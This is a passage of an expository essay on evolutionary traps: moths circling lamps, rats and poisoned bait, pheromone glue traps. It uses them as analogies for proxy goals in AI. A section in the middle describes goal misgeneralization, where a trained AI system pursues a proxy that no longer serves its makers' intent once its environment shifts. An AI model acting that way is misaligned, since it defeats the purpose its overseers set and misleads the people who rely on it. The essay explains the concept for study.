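# When animal rules of thumb misfire: moths at flames, rats and poison, moths in glue traps, and what they suggest about proxy goals in AI

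## Rules of thumb and the settings that shaped them

Many animals follow simple rules that link something they sense to something they do. These rules worked in the surroundings where the animals evolved, but some kill the animals that follow them in surroundings that people have altered. Three especially familiar cases are moths flying into flames, rats eating poison, and moths getting stuck in glue traps.

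Moths and other night-flying insects circle candle flames and electric lamps, sometimes until they burn or tire. The explanation now favored is a reflex that keeps a flying insect the right way up, which has replaced the popular idea that the moth mistakes the lamp for the moon.

Rats are wary of new foods and refuse any food they have learned to link with feeling ill. Poisoned bait still kills them when the poison is slow, because they don't feel ill until long after the meal.

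Males of many moth species find mates by following a scent that females release, called a sex pheromone. Growers bait sticky traps with a synthetic copy of the scent, and the males fly in and die in the glue.

### Why selection works through cues

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits spread or die out according to how well their bearers reproduce. An animal's fitness is its success in leaving surviving offspring. A trait becomes more common if it raises fitness on average across the situations its bearers actually meet. A rule of behaviour can go wrong fairly often and still spread, so long as its successes outweigh its failures. Situations that never arose did not affect that average, so selection could not shape what the rule does in them, and the animal's response might be sensible or fatal.

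No animal can directly sense its own fitness, and the number of its surviving young becomes clear only long after the choices that determined it. A migratory bird, for instance, has to choose a breeding site quickly, before it has any chicks to feed. *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* lists the cues such birds use instead: vegetation structure, food supply, shelter from predators, and the presence of other birds. To be useful, a cue must be detectable when the bird chooses and still reflect the site's quality some weeks later.

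A sign of this kind is called a cue, which is something an animal can detect and act on, such as brightness, taste or a scent. A rule of thumb is a simple link from cue to action that worked well enough on average in the past. Psychologists call much the same thing a heuristic, and *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb* (Hutchinson and Gigerenzer, 2005) brought together the psychological and biological research. One of its examples is an ant, *Leptothorax albipennis*, that nests in cracks in rock and has to judge whether a crack is big enough. On its first visit, the ant wanders over the floor for a fixed time, laying a scent trail. On its second visit, it takes a different path and judges the size by how often it crosses the old trail, without measuring the area directly. The crossing rate is inversely proportional to the floor area, so halving the area should double the crossings. In nests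 of half the area, ants crossed their trails 1.96 times as often.

An animal following a rule this simple can look as if it is pursuing a goal. A copepod, a tiny planktonic crustacean, swims between two lights as though each pulled on it with a force proportional to the light's intensity divided by the square of its distance. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer give a much simpler rule that produces the same path: the animal turns so that as much light as possible falls on a flat eye. Someone who saw only the path could easily think that the copepod was calculating the forces, which it never does.

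In *Caenorhabditis elegans foraging patterns follow a simple rule of thumb*, Madirolas, Al-Asmar and colleagues (2023) measured how well a cue tracks fitness for a small, bacteria-eating worm with about 300 neurons. They placed about ten worms at a time in the middle of a dish, at equal distances from five patches of bacteria of different densities, and counted the worms on each patch after two hours. The whole study used more than 20,000 worms and twelve strains of bacteria. Although the strains differ in size, shape and chemical make-up, the number of bacterial cells per unit of surface alone explained about 80 per cent of the variation in where the worms settled. The weight of food in a patch did not account for their choice.

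The team then fenced single worms onto patches with a copper ring and counted the eggs each laid in five hours, as a rough measure of fitness. Worms without food laid about 3 eggs, and worms on dense patches laid about 20. Across strains, the density at which patches began to attract worms rose in proportion to the density at which worms began to lay more eggs. Three of the eleven strains departed from this pattern. One of the three was the worms' usual food before the experiment, so a learned liking may explain that exception. Madirolas and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement may account for part of the remaining mismatch, since five hours of egg-laying is only part of a worm's lifetime reproduction. Even so, the match was close, and this is about as direct a test as anyone has made of a cue that stands in for fitness.

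One reason selection did not produce more accurate rules is that a cruder rule can win by using fewer resources. *Trust your gut*, a paper on how animals could use the state of their own bodies as information, points out that selection favours a mechanism only if the gain in reproduction outweighs the resources the mechanism uses, and that elaborate calculation would need a large brain.

Hutchinson and Gigerenzer give another reason for using simple rules, which would hold even if brains took no resources to build or run. A procedure with many adjustable parts tends to fit chance patterns in its sample that do not recur in new cases. In a test they describe, researchers compared procedures for judging which of two German cities has the larger population, using nine yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a university or a football team in the top league. They fitted each procedure to a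 sample of the 83 cities and tried it on the others. One procedure, Take The Best, goes through the cues in order of reliability and decides on the first that differs between the two cities, ignoring the rest. It did about as well as multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs every cue, or better. When the sample was small, it also nearly always beat two much more elaborate programs.

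This result supports simple rules only up to a point. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer concede that they had mostly tried simple procedures, and that some complex ones might do just as well. They also insist that a heuristic is "neither good nor bad per se", since each does well in some environments and badly in others. They mention an argument that animals in their natural surroundings avoid certain errors because they never have to apply their rules in new circumstances. Roads, lamps and baits create new circumstances, so animals that encounter them lose that protection.

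### When the surroundings change

A rule misfires when it operates as it always has but now produces a harmful result. The cue no longer accompanies the outcome that made the rule useful, even though the animal is healthy and its senses work.

Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) generalised this in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*. Organisms often rely on cues to decide how to behave and to time events in their lives. Where humans suddenly alter the environment, a formerly reliable cue may no longer predict good outcomes, and the organism's evolved response to it then lowers survival or reproduction. This situation is called an evolutionary trap, and animals caught in one often prefer the worse option.

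The link can break in two ways, according to Noonan's university lecture *Applied Evolutionary Ecology Part 2*, which draws the distinction from the 2002 paper. Sometimes the old cue still occurs and prompts the old response, but it no longer matches the conditions it used to indicate. American robins, for example, use air temperature to time their migration. They now reach their summer grounds earlier, but the growing season there has not shifted, so they wait 18 days longer for the first bare ground. In other cases, something new resembles the old cue closely enough to trigger the response. Sea turtles that eat jellyfish also swallow floating transparent plastic, which can block the gut and kill them.

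Schlaepfer and his co-authors treat ecological traps as one kind of evolutionary trap. An ecological trap concerns only the choice of habitat, while an evolutionary trap can involve any decision that an animal makes by cues, including what to eat and whom to mate with. Ecologists first described ecological traps in birds. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* gives a typical example, in which red-backed shrikes in north-west Europe prefer open land created by farming, although they reproduce less well there than in nearby forest. Lamps, baits and glue traps do not tempt animals to settle in a poor habitat, so only the broader term could fit them.

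Whether the example fits depends on how strictly one defines an evolutionary trap. Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, say that a researcher who claims to have found a trap must show that animals prefer one option to the others available, and that those who take it survive or reproduce less well than those who take something else. They call this a severe trap. If the animals can't tell the bad option from a better one and take both equally, it is an "equal-preference" trap.

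The giant jewel beetle of Australia is an example of the severe kind. Males recognise females by their size, red-brown colour and bumpy surface, and discarded brown beer bottles with a ring of small bumps near the base had all three. The males mobbed the bottles and ignored fertile females close by. When the manufacturer removed the bumps, the males returned to the females. *Trojan Females and Judas Goats* (Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing, 2017) reports that green bottles had never attracted them, so size and texture were not enough without the colour. The males' rule was sufficient as long as only females met all its conditions.

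Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing found 594 papers on traps, but only 44 had data showing both that animals did not avoid the poorer option and that it lowered their survival or reproduction. Some of the others were probably theory or review papers, but the small number is still a reason to use the word "trap" carefully. The requirement that an animal show a preference matters most for moths at lamps, because an insect held near a light by a reflex may not have preferred anything.

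### The same pattern in trained systems

The programs that compared German cities are simple enough to introduce the terms machine learning uses for this kind of failure. In the regression program, a fitting procedure, not a person, decided how much a university should count. It adjusted the weights until the program's answers matched the known populations of the sample cities as closely as possible. This adjustment is called training, and deployment is the use of the trained system on new cases, where people rely on its answers.

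The new cities in the test were picked at random from the same list as the sample, so whatever held for the sample roughly held for them. Suppose someone now used the program on towns in the United States. Many American universities are in small towns, and no American town has a team in the German football league. The program would still apply its old weights, and it might well rank a college town above a much larger city that has no university. This kind of difference between the situations that shaped a system and those in which it now acts is called a distribution shift.

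In this example, the university is a proxy for population. A proxy is a measurable or detectable stand-in that correlated with what was selected for but is not the same thing. Similarly, the number of bacterial cells on a patch is a proxy for the worm's fitness.

The city program answers a question and stops, so it has no goal to get wrong. Other trained systems act over many steps and change course when something blocks them, so we can ask what they are steering towards. A proxy goal is a stand-in that such a system pursues for its own sake, adjusting its actions to reach it.

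Writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, draw a parallel between evolution and training. Natural selection kept traits that raised reproduction in past environments, which produced animals that respond to brightness, taste and scent. Training keeps whatever scores well on the training cases, and on this view it may produce a system that pursues a proxy, something that only correlated with a high score. While the environment stays the same, the system's behaviour may look just as its makers hoped. If the environment changes, which is called a distribution shift, pursuing the proxy may no longer achieve the intended goal, yet the system still uses its skills to pursue it. This failure is known as goal misgeneralization. The moth at the flame, the poisoned rat and the male moth in the glue trap are familiar illustrations of what may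 happen to such a system, or to the people who rely on it.

But the three animals fail in different ways. At a lamp, a reflex for staying upright steers the insect around the light, and the insect need not want to reach it. The rat has learned from earlier meals which foods are safe, and because the poison acts slowly, it wrongly expects the bait to be safe too. The male moth searches for the source of a scent, correcting his course on the way, and finds it in a glue trap.

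## Moths at candle flames and lamps

The best-known explanation of why moths fly into flames is that they mistake the flame for the moon. The moon is so distant that its direction hardly changes as a moth crosses a field, so a moth that keeps it at a fixed angle to its heading flies straight. A candle is close, so its direction changes quickly as the moth flies past. To hold the same angle, the moth has to keep turning, and it spirals into the flame.

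Richard Dawkins, an evolutionary biologist, made this account famous in *The God Delusion* (2006), where he used it as an example of a useful rule with a fatal side effect. He argued that we should ask what rule, useful on dark nights, makes a moth fly into a candle, rather than what good it does the moth to burn itself. In a detailed retelling by Anele, a columnist for the Nigerian newspaper *Vanguard*, the moth's rule might be to keep the light at an angle of 30 degrees. This works only if the light is at optical infinity, which means far enough away for its rays to arrive parallel. Dawkins tentatively suggested that religion is also a by-product of something useful, children's readiness to believe what their elders tell them.

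The idea is much older than the book. In 1911 the Swiss physician Felix Santschi shaded the sun from homing ants and showed them its reflection in a mirror, and the ants changed course to match the reflection. In 1917 the German zoologist Wolfgang von Buddenbrock described insects, especially caterpillars, that kept a constant angle to a light, which he called a light-compass movement. Biologists usually trace the moon explanation of moths at lamps to him.

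### The spiral and its weak point

The path that the compass account predicts follows from a short calculation. Put the light at the centre. Let r be the moth's distance from it, θ the angle through which the moth has travelled around it, in radians, and α the angle between the moth's heading and the direction of the light. A moth flying at speed v approaches the light at the rate v cos α and moves sideways around it at the rate v sin α:

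dr/dt = −v cos α

r dθ/dt = v sin α

Dividing the top equation by the bottom one removes the speed and leaves dr/dθ = −r cot α. If the moth starts at distance r0, the solution is

r = r0 exp(−θ cot α)

This curve is a logarithmic spiral. Every full loop adds 2π to θ, so every loop multiplies the distance by the same factor, exp(−2π cot α).

At α = 80° the factor is 0.33. A moth that starts one metre from the candle is 33 centimetres away after one loop and 11 centimetres away after two, and it comes within a centimetre after a little more than four. This is roughly the path people imagine. At Dawkins's 30°, the factor is about one in 53,000. A moth starting a metre away would come within a centimetre before going halfway round, so an observer would see a slightly bent dive and no circling.

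When α is exactly 90°, the moth circles the light, and at larger angles it spirals outward. At α = 100°, each loop triples its distance from the light, so a moth that starts one metre away is three metres away after one loop and nine after two.

This last case is the weak point of the account. A compass is useful because it lets an animal hold any course, including one that leads away from the moon. If moths cross a garden in all directions, about half have the lamp ahead of them when they fix their angle and half have it behind. Those with the lamp behind them should spiral outwards, so a lamp should drive off as many moths as it draws in. In Anele's retelling, the rule could use "any acute angle", but the account gives no reason why the angle should be acute.

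A defender of the compass account can reply that people notice the moths that arrive and overlook the ones that leave, so the objection doesn't refute the account by itself. If the account is right, though, cameras near a lamp should record outward spirals as well as inward ones, and only a few near-circles. A moth's distance from the lamp changes by less than a factor of two per loop only if α is within about six degrees of a right angle, which would be true of about one moth in fourteen if the angles were evenly spread.

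Yash Sondhi, who studies moth vision, told Physics World that the moon account also seemed to ignore a lot of basic ecology (*Researchers solve mystery of why flying insects gather at artificial light*). A great many kinds of insect gather at lamps, and the account required all of them to be flying straight courses by the moon.

### What the cameras recorded

For a long time nobody could test such predictions properly, because it is very hard to film small insects in three dimensions in near darkness. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, filmed them with high-speed cameras and infrared lighting, which insects apparently cannot see. In a Costa Rican forest they aimed two cameras at a space about two metres wide around an ultraviolet lamp and made 477 recordings, most at 500 frames per second. The recordings include insects from ten orders,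 which are broad groups such as beetles or flies. Moths and butterflies, a single order, account for 387 of the 448 recordings that the team sorted by order, so the evidence for the other nine is thinner.

Three flight patterns recurred. Some insects orbited the lamp at a steady speed, with their bodies banked towards it. Others stalled as they flew away from the lamp, climbing more and more steeply and losing speed until they stopped making progress. Insects that passed directly over the lamp often flipped onto their backs and dived to the ground. Many of these righted themselves below the lamp, climbed over it and flipped again.

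The table gives the number of recordings in which Fabian and colleagues saw each pattern. One recording can contain more than one.

| Lighting | Recordings | Orbit | Stall | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lamp | 41 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Bulb facing down | 125 | 96 | 82 | 83 |
| Vertical tube | 127 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| Bulb facing up | 83 | 16 | 38 | 44 |
| Lit sheet on the ground | 46 | 0 | 1 | 42 |
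| Lit sheet overhead | 55 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The field recordings showed the insects' flight paths but not exactly how they held their bodies, so the team measured that with motion capture. They glued a tiny frame with three reflective markers to each insect's back. Eight infrared cameras around a two-metre-wide tent then tracked the markers as the insect flew around a lamp inside. The subjects were ten yellow underwing moths, three atlas moths and fourteen dragonflies of two species. Dragonflies fly by day and don't usually gather at lamps.

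Few of the insects flew straight at the light. In all four groups, they tended to fly at right angles to the direction of the lamp. They also tilted their backs towards it. Fabian and colleagues scored this tilt from −1 (directly away from the lamp) to 1 (directly towards it), and the four groups averaged between 0.79 and 0.84. Common darter dragonflies flying in the dark scored 0.17. The yellow underwings typically banked by about 14 degrees under a softly lit ceiling and 48 degrees near the lamp.

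*Noctua pronuba*, one of the underwings in the tent, tilted its back to the lamp like the others, even though there is some evidence that the species orients by the night sky. Sotthibandhu and Baker described that orientation in 1979, in a paper that Fabian and colleagues cite for the moon account.

### Why turning the back to the light works under an open sky

Biologists already knew from experiments on tethered insects that a flying insect keeps its back, or dorsal side, turned to the brightest part of what it sees. They call this the dorsal light response.

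A flying insect needs to know which way is up, because its wings push it roughly towards its own back, and that push holds it in the air only while its back faces upwards. People can feel which way is down, partly through the inner ear, but this sense is of little use to an animal that manoeuvres hard, because an organ that detects gravity also detects the body's own acceleration and cannot separate the two. Samuel Fabian told KIOS's *Why do moths fly in circles around a light?* (2024), a public-radio report, that a swerving insect can undergo about five times the acceleration of gravity, which would swamp the gravity signal. Scientific American's *Why Insects Are Lured to Lights in the Night* adds that insects' sense organs are tiny.

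Insects have other ways to keep steady, but most of their balance senses measure how fast the body is rotating, not how it is oriented relative to the ground, so small errors can add up. A large dragonfly can glide and is fairly stable without steering, but a small fly cannot glide and has to correct itself constantly.

The sky fills this gap because it has been the brightest thing in view for as long as insects have flown, even at night and especially in violet and ultraviolet light. An insect can turn itself the right way up by turning its back to the brightness, which it can do almost instantly, without measuring gravity or remembering anything. Fabian told KIOS that this system worked very well until people invented lamps.

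Near a lamp, the same response accounts for all three patterns. If the lamp is above the insect and to one side, the insect rolls its back towards it, so its wings push it partly sideways into a banked turn. It then circles the lamp much as a ball swung on a string circles the hand, constantly pulled inwards and upwards without reaching it. If the insect is flying away from the lamp, tilting its back towards the light raises its head, so it climbs until it stalls. If the lamp is directly below, the insect turns upside down to keep its back to the light, and its wings drive it into the ground.

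### Tests of the reflex

If insects use brightness to tell which way is up, the position of a light should matter more than its presence. Fabian and colleagues tested this by spreading a white sheet on the forest floor and lighting it from close above. Insects inverted in 42 of 46 recordings. When the researchers instead stretched a sheet about two and a half metres above the ground and shone the lamp up at it, so that it glowed like a patch of sky, insects inverted in only 2 of 55 recordings and orbited in one. They flew along under the sheet and did not cluster around the lamp. A typical path was 1.21 times as long as the straight line between its ends, compared with 3.21 times near a bare lamp. This result is very hard to explain if light itself attracts insects at close range, because they could have flown up to it.

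Smaller insects reacted the same way. The team put honeybees, mayflies, caddisflies, small moths and several kinds of fly into a clear box 20 centimetres across. The insects flew up steadily when ultraviolet light came from above. When it came from below, all except the vinegar flies tipped over soon after take-off and crashed. The flies did not tip over above a white LED, so the response seems to depend on short wavelengths, at least in flies.

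Fabian and colleagues also built a simulated insect, to find out whether the reflex alone could hold one near a lamp. Three steering rules rotated its body, each at a rate proportional to an error:

- k1 times the angle between its back and the direction of the lamp
- k2 times the angle between its back and the true vertical
- k3 times the angle between its body and its direction of travel

The k2 rule represents whatever other sense of "up" the insect has. In the main example, k1 was 15 per second and k2 was 1, so the lamp had a much stronger influence. With these settings, whether the simulated insect orbited, stalled or inverted depended only on where it started.

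The team then ran 300 five-second simulations with random starting points and random values for most of the settings, including k1 and k2. The typical insect's distance from the lamp changed at −0.06 metres per second, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without the response to the lamp, it moved away at 1.85 metres per second. So the reflex is enough to trap an insect, although simulations cannot show that real insects do nothing else.

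In the same model, simulated insects followed the compass rule by holding the lamp at a fixed angle. Some spiralled inwards, but they did not consistently fly at right angles to the lamp's direction, as real insects do. The paper gives a typical change in distance of −1.75 metres per second for these runs and describes it as escape, but in the other runs a negative figure meant approach. The shapes of the paths are therefore safer evidence than this number.

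An outdoor experiment in Cambridge separated the two explanations more directly. Fabian and colleagues hung up two ultraviolet lamps, waited for an insect to orbit one, then switched that lamp off and the other on. An insect steering by compass keeps its reference light on the same side, so if the old lamp was on its left, it should keep the new one on its left and go on circling in the same direction. An insect following the reflex could circle in either direction, because it can roll either way to turn its back to the light. In 37 of 70 recordings the insect began to orbit the new lamp, and in 25 of those 37 it reversed direction. Most of these insects were day-flying butterflies, which limits the evidence about moths, but 9 of the 12 owlet moths (family Noctuidae) also reversed.

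The compass theory also has difficulty explaining why insects turn upside down, since holding a light at a fixed angle gives them no reason to. Fabian told Physics Today that none of the rival theories explains this behaviour (*Why insects orbit light at night*, 2024). Heat cannot be what attracts insects either, because LEDs give off almost no infrared and still trap them in large numbers. If insects were fleeing towards what looked like a gap in the leaves, they would fly straight at the lamp instead of circling it. An insect blinded by glare would be unlikely to keep its back turned so accurately to the lamp.

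### What the reflex leaves unexplained

Oleander hawkmoths and vinegar flies did not fit the pattern. Three oleander hawkmoths flew over upward-facing lamps without orbiting or flipping, and their tilt score was 0.24, barely higher than that of dragonflies in the dark. Vinegar flies were also unaffected. But Scientific American's *Why Insects Are Attracted to Light at Night* reports that light traps in the field often catch oleander hawkmoths. Fabian suggested in that article that some species may be able to strengthen or weaken the response depending on circumstances. This may well be right, but so far it is a guess to explain the exception.

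The moon is harder to explain. When it is low, the brightest point in view is off to one side, so a strict dorsal light response should tilt the insect towards it. The same should happen at dawn and at the edge of a wood. Fabian and colleagues say they do not understand why insects don't tilt towards natural lights in the sky. Insects' eyes may adapt separately to bright and dark parts of the view, but nobody has tested this for moths at lamps.

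The recordings are also short and taken close to the lamp. The typical field clip lasts 1.7 seconds, and most of the continuous laboratory tracks lie within half a metre of the lamp. The insects that the team could track in the field averaged 29 millimetres long, although most of those at the lamp were under a centimetre. The team used ultraviolet lamps and white LEDs and did not film a flame. A candle gives off far less short-wave light than an ultraviolet lamp, so while it is reasonable to infer that the result applies to candles, this still needs to be tested.

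Hope (2026) told listeners of *Earth Notes*, a northern Arizona radio series, that the study was conclusive proof that insects do not confuse lamps with the moon. The paper's conclusion is only that the dorsal light response is the most plausible explanation. The evidence against the moon account is strong for insects already close to a lamp, but it is much less informative about how they got there.

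### How moths come to be near a lamp

Field counts had suggested that lamps attract insects from some distance. IGB (2016), a German freshwater research institute, reported a two-year experiment in a dark-sky reserve north-west of Berlin in which street lamps attracted moths within a radius of about 23 metres. *Towards Insect-Friendly Road Lighting* gives a distance of more than 40 metres for water insects such as mayflies and caddisflies.

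In *Shedding light with harmonic radar*, Degen, Storms and colleagues (2024) expected most moths released near street lamps to fly to one, but radar tracking showed that only 4 per cent of the moths tested did. According to Degen (2024), in *Data from: Shedding light with harmonic radar*, the team released male moths one at a time at the centre of a ring of six sodium street lamps, each 85 metres away, with the lamps on for some flights and off for others. Each moth carried a 12-millimetre antenna that returned the radar signal. The team followed 95 moths, up to a kilometre from the release point, according to the University of Würzburg's *Light Pollution Disturbs Moths Even in the Dark* (2024). Fabian and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, report that 2 out of 50 moths flew to a lamp.

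This figure is low given how the lamps were arranged. Six lamps on a ring of radius 85 metres stand 85 metres apart, so a moth that leaves the centre in a random straight line has about an even chance of passing within 23 metres of one. If lamps captured every moth that came that close, about half should have ended up at a lamp. If they captured only moths that passed within about two metres, the catch would be about 4 per cent, as observed. The comparison is rough because real moths wander and may fly well above the lamps, and because the radar team worked mainly with hawkmoths and lappet moths, whereas the field counts covered moths in general. With only two captures, the true rate could also be several times higher. Still, the result is consistent with Fabian and colleagues' suggestion that lamps mostly trap insects that happen to be passing.

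The lamps did affect moths that never reached them. Both hawkmoths and lappet moths flew more winding paths when the lamps were on, even outside the lit area. The lamps also acted as a barrier for lappet moths, but only when the moon was not available as a cue. The team does not yet understand this interaction with the moon, but it suggests that celestial cues matter at a distance, whatever happens close to the bulb.

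Other work confirms that some moths steer by the sky. Degen and colleagues found that male privet hawkmoths use the moon for orientation and reach females faster when it is higher. A 2025 study, *Bogong moths use a stellar compass for long-distance navigation at night*, examined an Australian species that migrates up to 1,000 kilometres to caves the moths have never visited. The experimenters tethered moths in a flight simulator, cancelled the Earth's magnetic field and showed them a natural moonless sky, and the moths still headed in the right direction for the season. Discover's *Australia’s Migrating Moth Travels Over 600 Miles Using an Invisible Magnetic Sense* describes later work by the same group, which found that these moths also have a magnetic compass. The team caught its moths with a light. Moths can therefore have a celestial compass, as the popular account says, but present evidence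 indicates that it does not cause the circling.

Later studies have mostly tested other effects of light and have not repeated Fabian's experiments, but several complicate the idea that lamps simply attract moths. In 2025, *Skyglow-Induced Luminance Gradients Influence Orientation in a Migratory Moth* reported that fall armyworm moths consistently flew towards the darker parts of the sky, even when this took them off their migratory course.

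Briolat, Galloway and colleagues, in *Severe and widespread reductions in night-time activity of nocturnal moths* (2026), put 843 wild moths of 23 species into separate outdoor chambers and filmed them through the night. White LED light of 10 lux, about the level directly under a street lamp, reduced their activity by 85 per cent on average compared with natural darkness. This helps explain why moths that land beside a lamp often sit there for hours. The lamps shone from above, so the experiment did not test the back-tilting reflex.

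Two other experiments are harder to reconcile with the view that light doesn't attract moths at all. Jägerbrand, Andersson and Nilsson Tengelin (2023), in *Dose–effects in behavioural responses of moths to light*, kept greater wax moths in a dark box with an LED. The moths walked on the lamp more often as it grew brighter, which a reflex for staying upright in the air doesn't explain. Fabusova, Gaston and Troscianko (2024), in *Pulsed artificial light at night alters moth flight behaviour*, exposed 428 wild moths to brief pulses like those of passing headlights. Pulses from a cool white LED increased erratic flight, as expected from the reflex, but also increased flight towards the light. Some species may therefore approach light as well as tilt their backs to it, and the reflex may only keep them there once they arrive.

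### What changes if the moth is not drawn to the light

The number of moths around a lamp depends on how long each one stays as well as on how many arrive, so a crowd doesn't prove that the lamp attracted them. Suppose that six moths a minute fly through the space around a lamp, whether or not it is lit. If each crosses in two seconds, a person glancing at the lamp will usually see none. If the reflex holds each moth for ten minutes, there will be about sixty, even though the lamp has brought in no extra moths.

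So even a large count of insects at a lamp cannot show the preference that Robertson and Blumstein require for a severe trap. The lamp still fits Schlaepfer and his colleagues' broader definition of an evolutionary trap.

Dawkins's general point still holds with the different mechanism. A rule that served insects well under the night sky kills them near lamps, and it would be a mistake to look for some benefit in the burning. But the rule controls posture, and the brightness that triggers it used to indicate which way was up, not a place worth reaching. The moth continually corrects the angle of its body with some precision, and its position near the lamp is only a by-product of those corrections. Its circling is therefore no evidence that it has a goal of reaching the light, whether or not moths have goals at all. If the reflex works the same way at a candle, a moth can stall or flip above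 the flame and fall into it without ever having steered towards it.

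## Rats and poisoned bait

A rat's response to food changes with experience, unlike the reflex that traps an insect at a lamp. After one bad meal, a rat may refuse that food for months, so a bait that makes a rat ill without killing it is unlikely to work on the same rat later.

Most of the research is on the Norway rat, or brown rat (*Rattus norvegicus*). It lives close to people in much of the world, and laboratory rats descend from it.

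### How a rat tests a new food

An animal that eats many kinds of food often comes across unfamiliar food and can't know beforehand whether it is nourishing or poisonous. The animal may go hungry when its usual food runs out if it refuses everything new, but it may die if it eats a full meal of something new straight away.

*The Norway rat, from an obnoxious pest to a laboratory pet* (Modlinska and Pisula, 2020) describes how rats respond to unfamiliar food. A rat avoids the food at first, then eats small samples. If it falls ill, it refuses that food from then on; otherwise, it eats more. Biologists call the initial wariness food neophobia and the later refusal bait shyness.

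Eating only a little of an unfamiliar food can save a rat from poisoned bait. Suppose, for illustration, that every 10 grams of a bait contain a lethal dose of a poison that causes illness within a few hours. *A review of the current knowledge of rodent behaviour* (Clapperton, 2006) cites a study in which laboratory rats ate nine or ten meals a night of about 2.3 grams each. A rat that ate the bait as ordinary food could reach the lethal dose at its fifth meal, possibly before it felt ill. If it stopped after one gram, it would miss part of one night's food but get only a tenth of the lethal dose, feel ill, recover and never touch the bait again.

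The procedure has limits even in natural conditions. Clapperton cites an experiment in which wild rats could choose from several unfamiliar foods at once. To learn which food was poisonous, a rat would have needed to eat them far enough apart in time to distinguish their effects, and the rats did not do this.

Small samples matter all the more because rats apparently cannot vomit. When many mammals swallow poison, nausea stops them eating and teaches them to avoid the food, and vomiting gets rid of what is still in the stomach. *Emesis in Rodents* (De Sousa, Nemoto and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than a century of evidence on whether rodents can vomit. In the most direct test, researchers gave six rodent species, including rats, three substances that make other animals vomit, and none of the rodents vomited or retched.

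There are scattered reports of rodents vomiting, most of them about mice, including a recent claim that mice vomited liquid. De Sousa and colleagues conclude that there is limited evidence of retching but no proof of vomiting. They suggest that the anatomy where the gullet meets the stomach, or the nervous control of the muscles involved, may prevent vomiting, but say that these explanations still need testing.

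Rats can't vomit, so a rat has little protection once it has swallowed a lethal dose, and its safety depends on how much it eats before it finds out that a food is harmful. The evidence doesn't show that this is why rats evolved their caution, since animals that can vomit, including people, also learn to avoid foods that made them ill. *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse* (Riley, Manke and Huang, 2022) describes a survey of 517 people in which about a quarter reported an aversion to some alcoholic drink, linked to their earlier drinking.

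### How wary wild rats are

Much of rats' suspicion concerns new objects, though popular accounts often describe them as deeply suspicious of new food. Clapperton reports that rats may take several days to eat from a new container but normally eat a new food by the end of the first night. In one experiment, wild-caught rats ate more poisoned bait from a familiar container than ordinary food from a new one. Other researchers calculated that an unfamiliar bait container increases the time rats take to eat a lethal dose from one day to two for brodifacoum, a very potent slow-acting poison, and from one day to fourteen for difenacoum, a related poison.

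Wariness also varies greatly between populations. Norway rats on Breaksea and Hawea, two New Zealand islands where rats had lived without human contact for many generations, did not appear to be wary of unfamiliar things. But the researchers were trying to eradicate the rats, and they recorded whether the rats took the bait, not how they behaved when they first found it.

Modlinska and Stryjek (2016), in *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment*, filmed that first encounter in a colony of about 50 wild rats on a farm outside Warsaw. Nobody had poisoned or trapped the colony for four years. The rats were used to change because they fed on stored crops, compost, horse feed and dog food, and the owner often moved the hay and furniture around them.

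In the first experiment, Modlinska and Stryjek put out three food pellets each evening. On some evenings they coated one with a spice new to the rats, such as cinnamon or turmeric. In 11 of 15 trials the rats took the spiced pellet last, and in two others they left it. The second experiment used two compartments, one with 15 familiar pellets and the other with 15 spiced ones. The rats more often approached the spiced food, sniffed it and went away without taking any. They were also slower to take it on the first day, but this delay had disappeared by the third. On 23 of the 25 days with spiced food, they took every spiced pellet before morning.

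Modlinska and Stryjek interpret this as brief caution about a new object, without real food neophobia, partly because they saw no sampling. However, the rats carried every pellet out of the box before eating it, so the cameras could not show whether a rat nibbled a corner and waited. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how readily rats collect new food than of how they eat it.

Researchers have two explanations for such differences. One is that centuries of poisoning and trapping favoured wary rats, so populations away from people either never became as wary or lost the trait. The other is that rats get used to novelty when their surroundings change constantly. The Warsaw colony fits both, because its surroundings changed often and it had not been poisoned recently. Individual experience also matters. Clapperton reports that rats that have survived a poisoning campaign are more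 neophobic than rats that have never encountered poison.

Neophobia is therefore an unreliable defence. Rats in a population that readily takes new food have to rely mostly on what they learn after eating it.

### How rats link food with illness

During the Second World War, rodent damage prompted research into why baits failed. In experiments published in 1953, Rzóska fed rats a food mixed with poison. As Riley and colleagues recount, rats that ate this bait and survived refused it the next time. Rzóska then put the same poison into a different food, and the rats readily ate it.

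The rats would have refused the second bait as well if they had learned to recognise the poison. Rzóska concluded that they had linked their illness with the food that carried the poison. This rule is useful even against poisons that a rat cannot taste, because the rat needs to recognise only the food. But the rat has to learn again whenever the food changes, even if the poison is the same.

The psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues found the same kind of learning while studying the effects of radiation in the early 1950s. They noticed that rats given water in plastic bottles during exposure later avoided plastic bottles but still drank from glass ones. Perhaps the plastic had given the water a taste, so the team tried again with saccharin, a sweetener the rats had not tasted before. After a single exposure to radiation while drinking saccharin solution, the rats drank much less of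 it than unexposed rats, and the effect lasted for more than 30 days. Other researchers later found such an aversion in rats tested after a gap of 53 weeks.

In 1966 Garcia's group published two experiments that psychologists found hard to accept. The first showed that the cues rats connect with harm depend on the kind of harm. In Riley and colleagues' summary, rats linked the taste of saccharin with illness from radiation, and lights and sounds with electric shocks to their feet.

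This selectivity helps a rat that falls ill some time after a meal. By then it has seen and heard many things, nearly all of them irrelevant. If it considers mainly what it has tasted, there are far fewer possible causes, and the right one is probably among them. Rozin (1971) concluded more broadly from these findings that learning mechanisms themselves differ according to the situation in which an animal has to learn.

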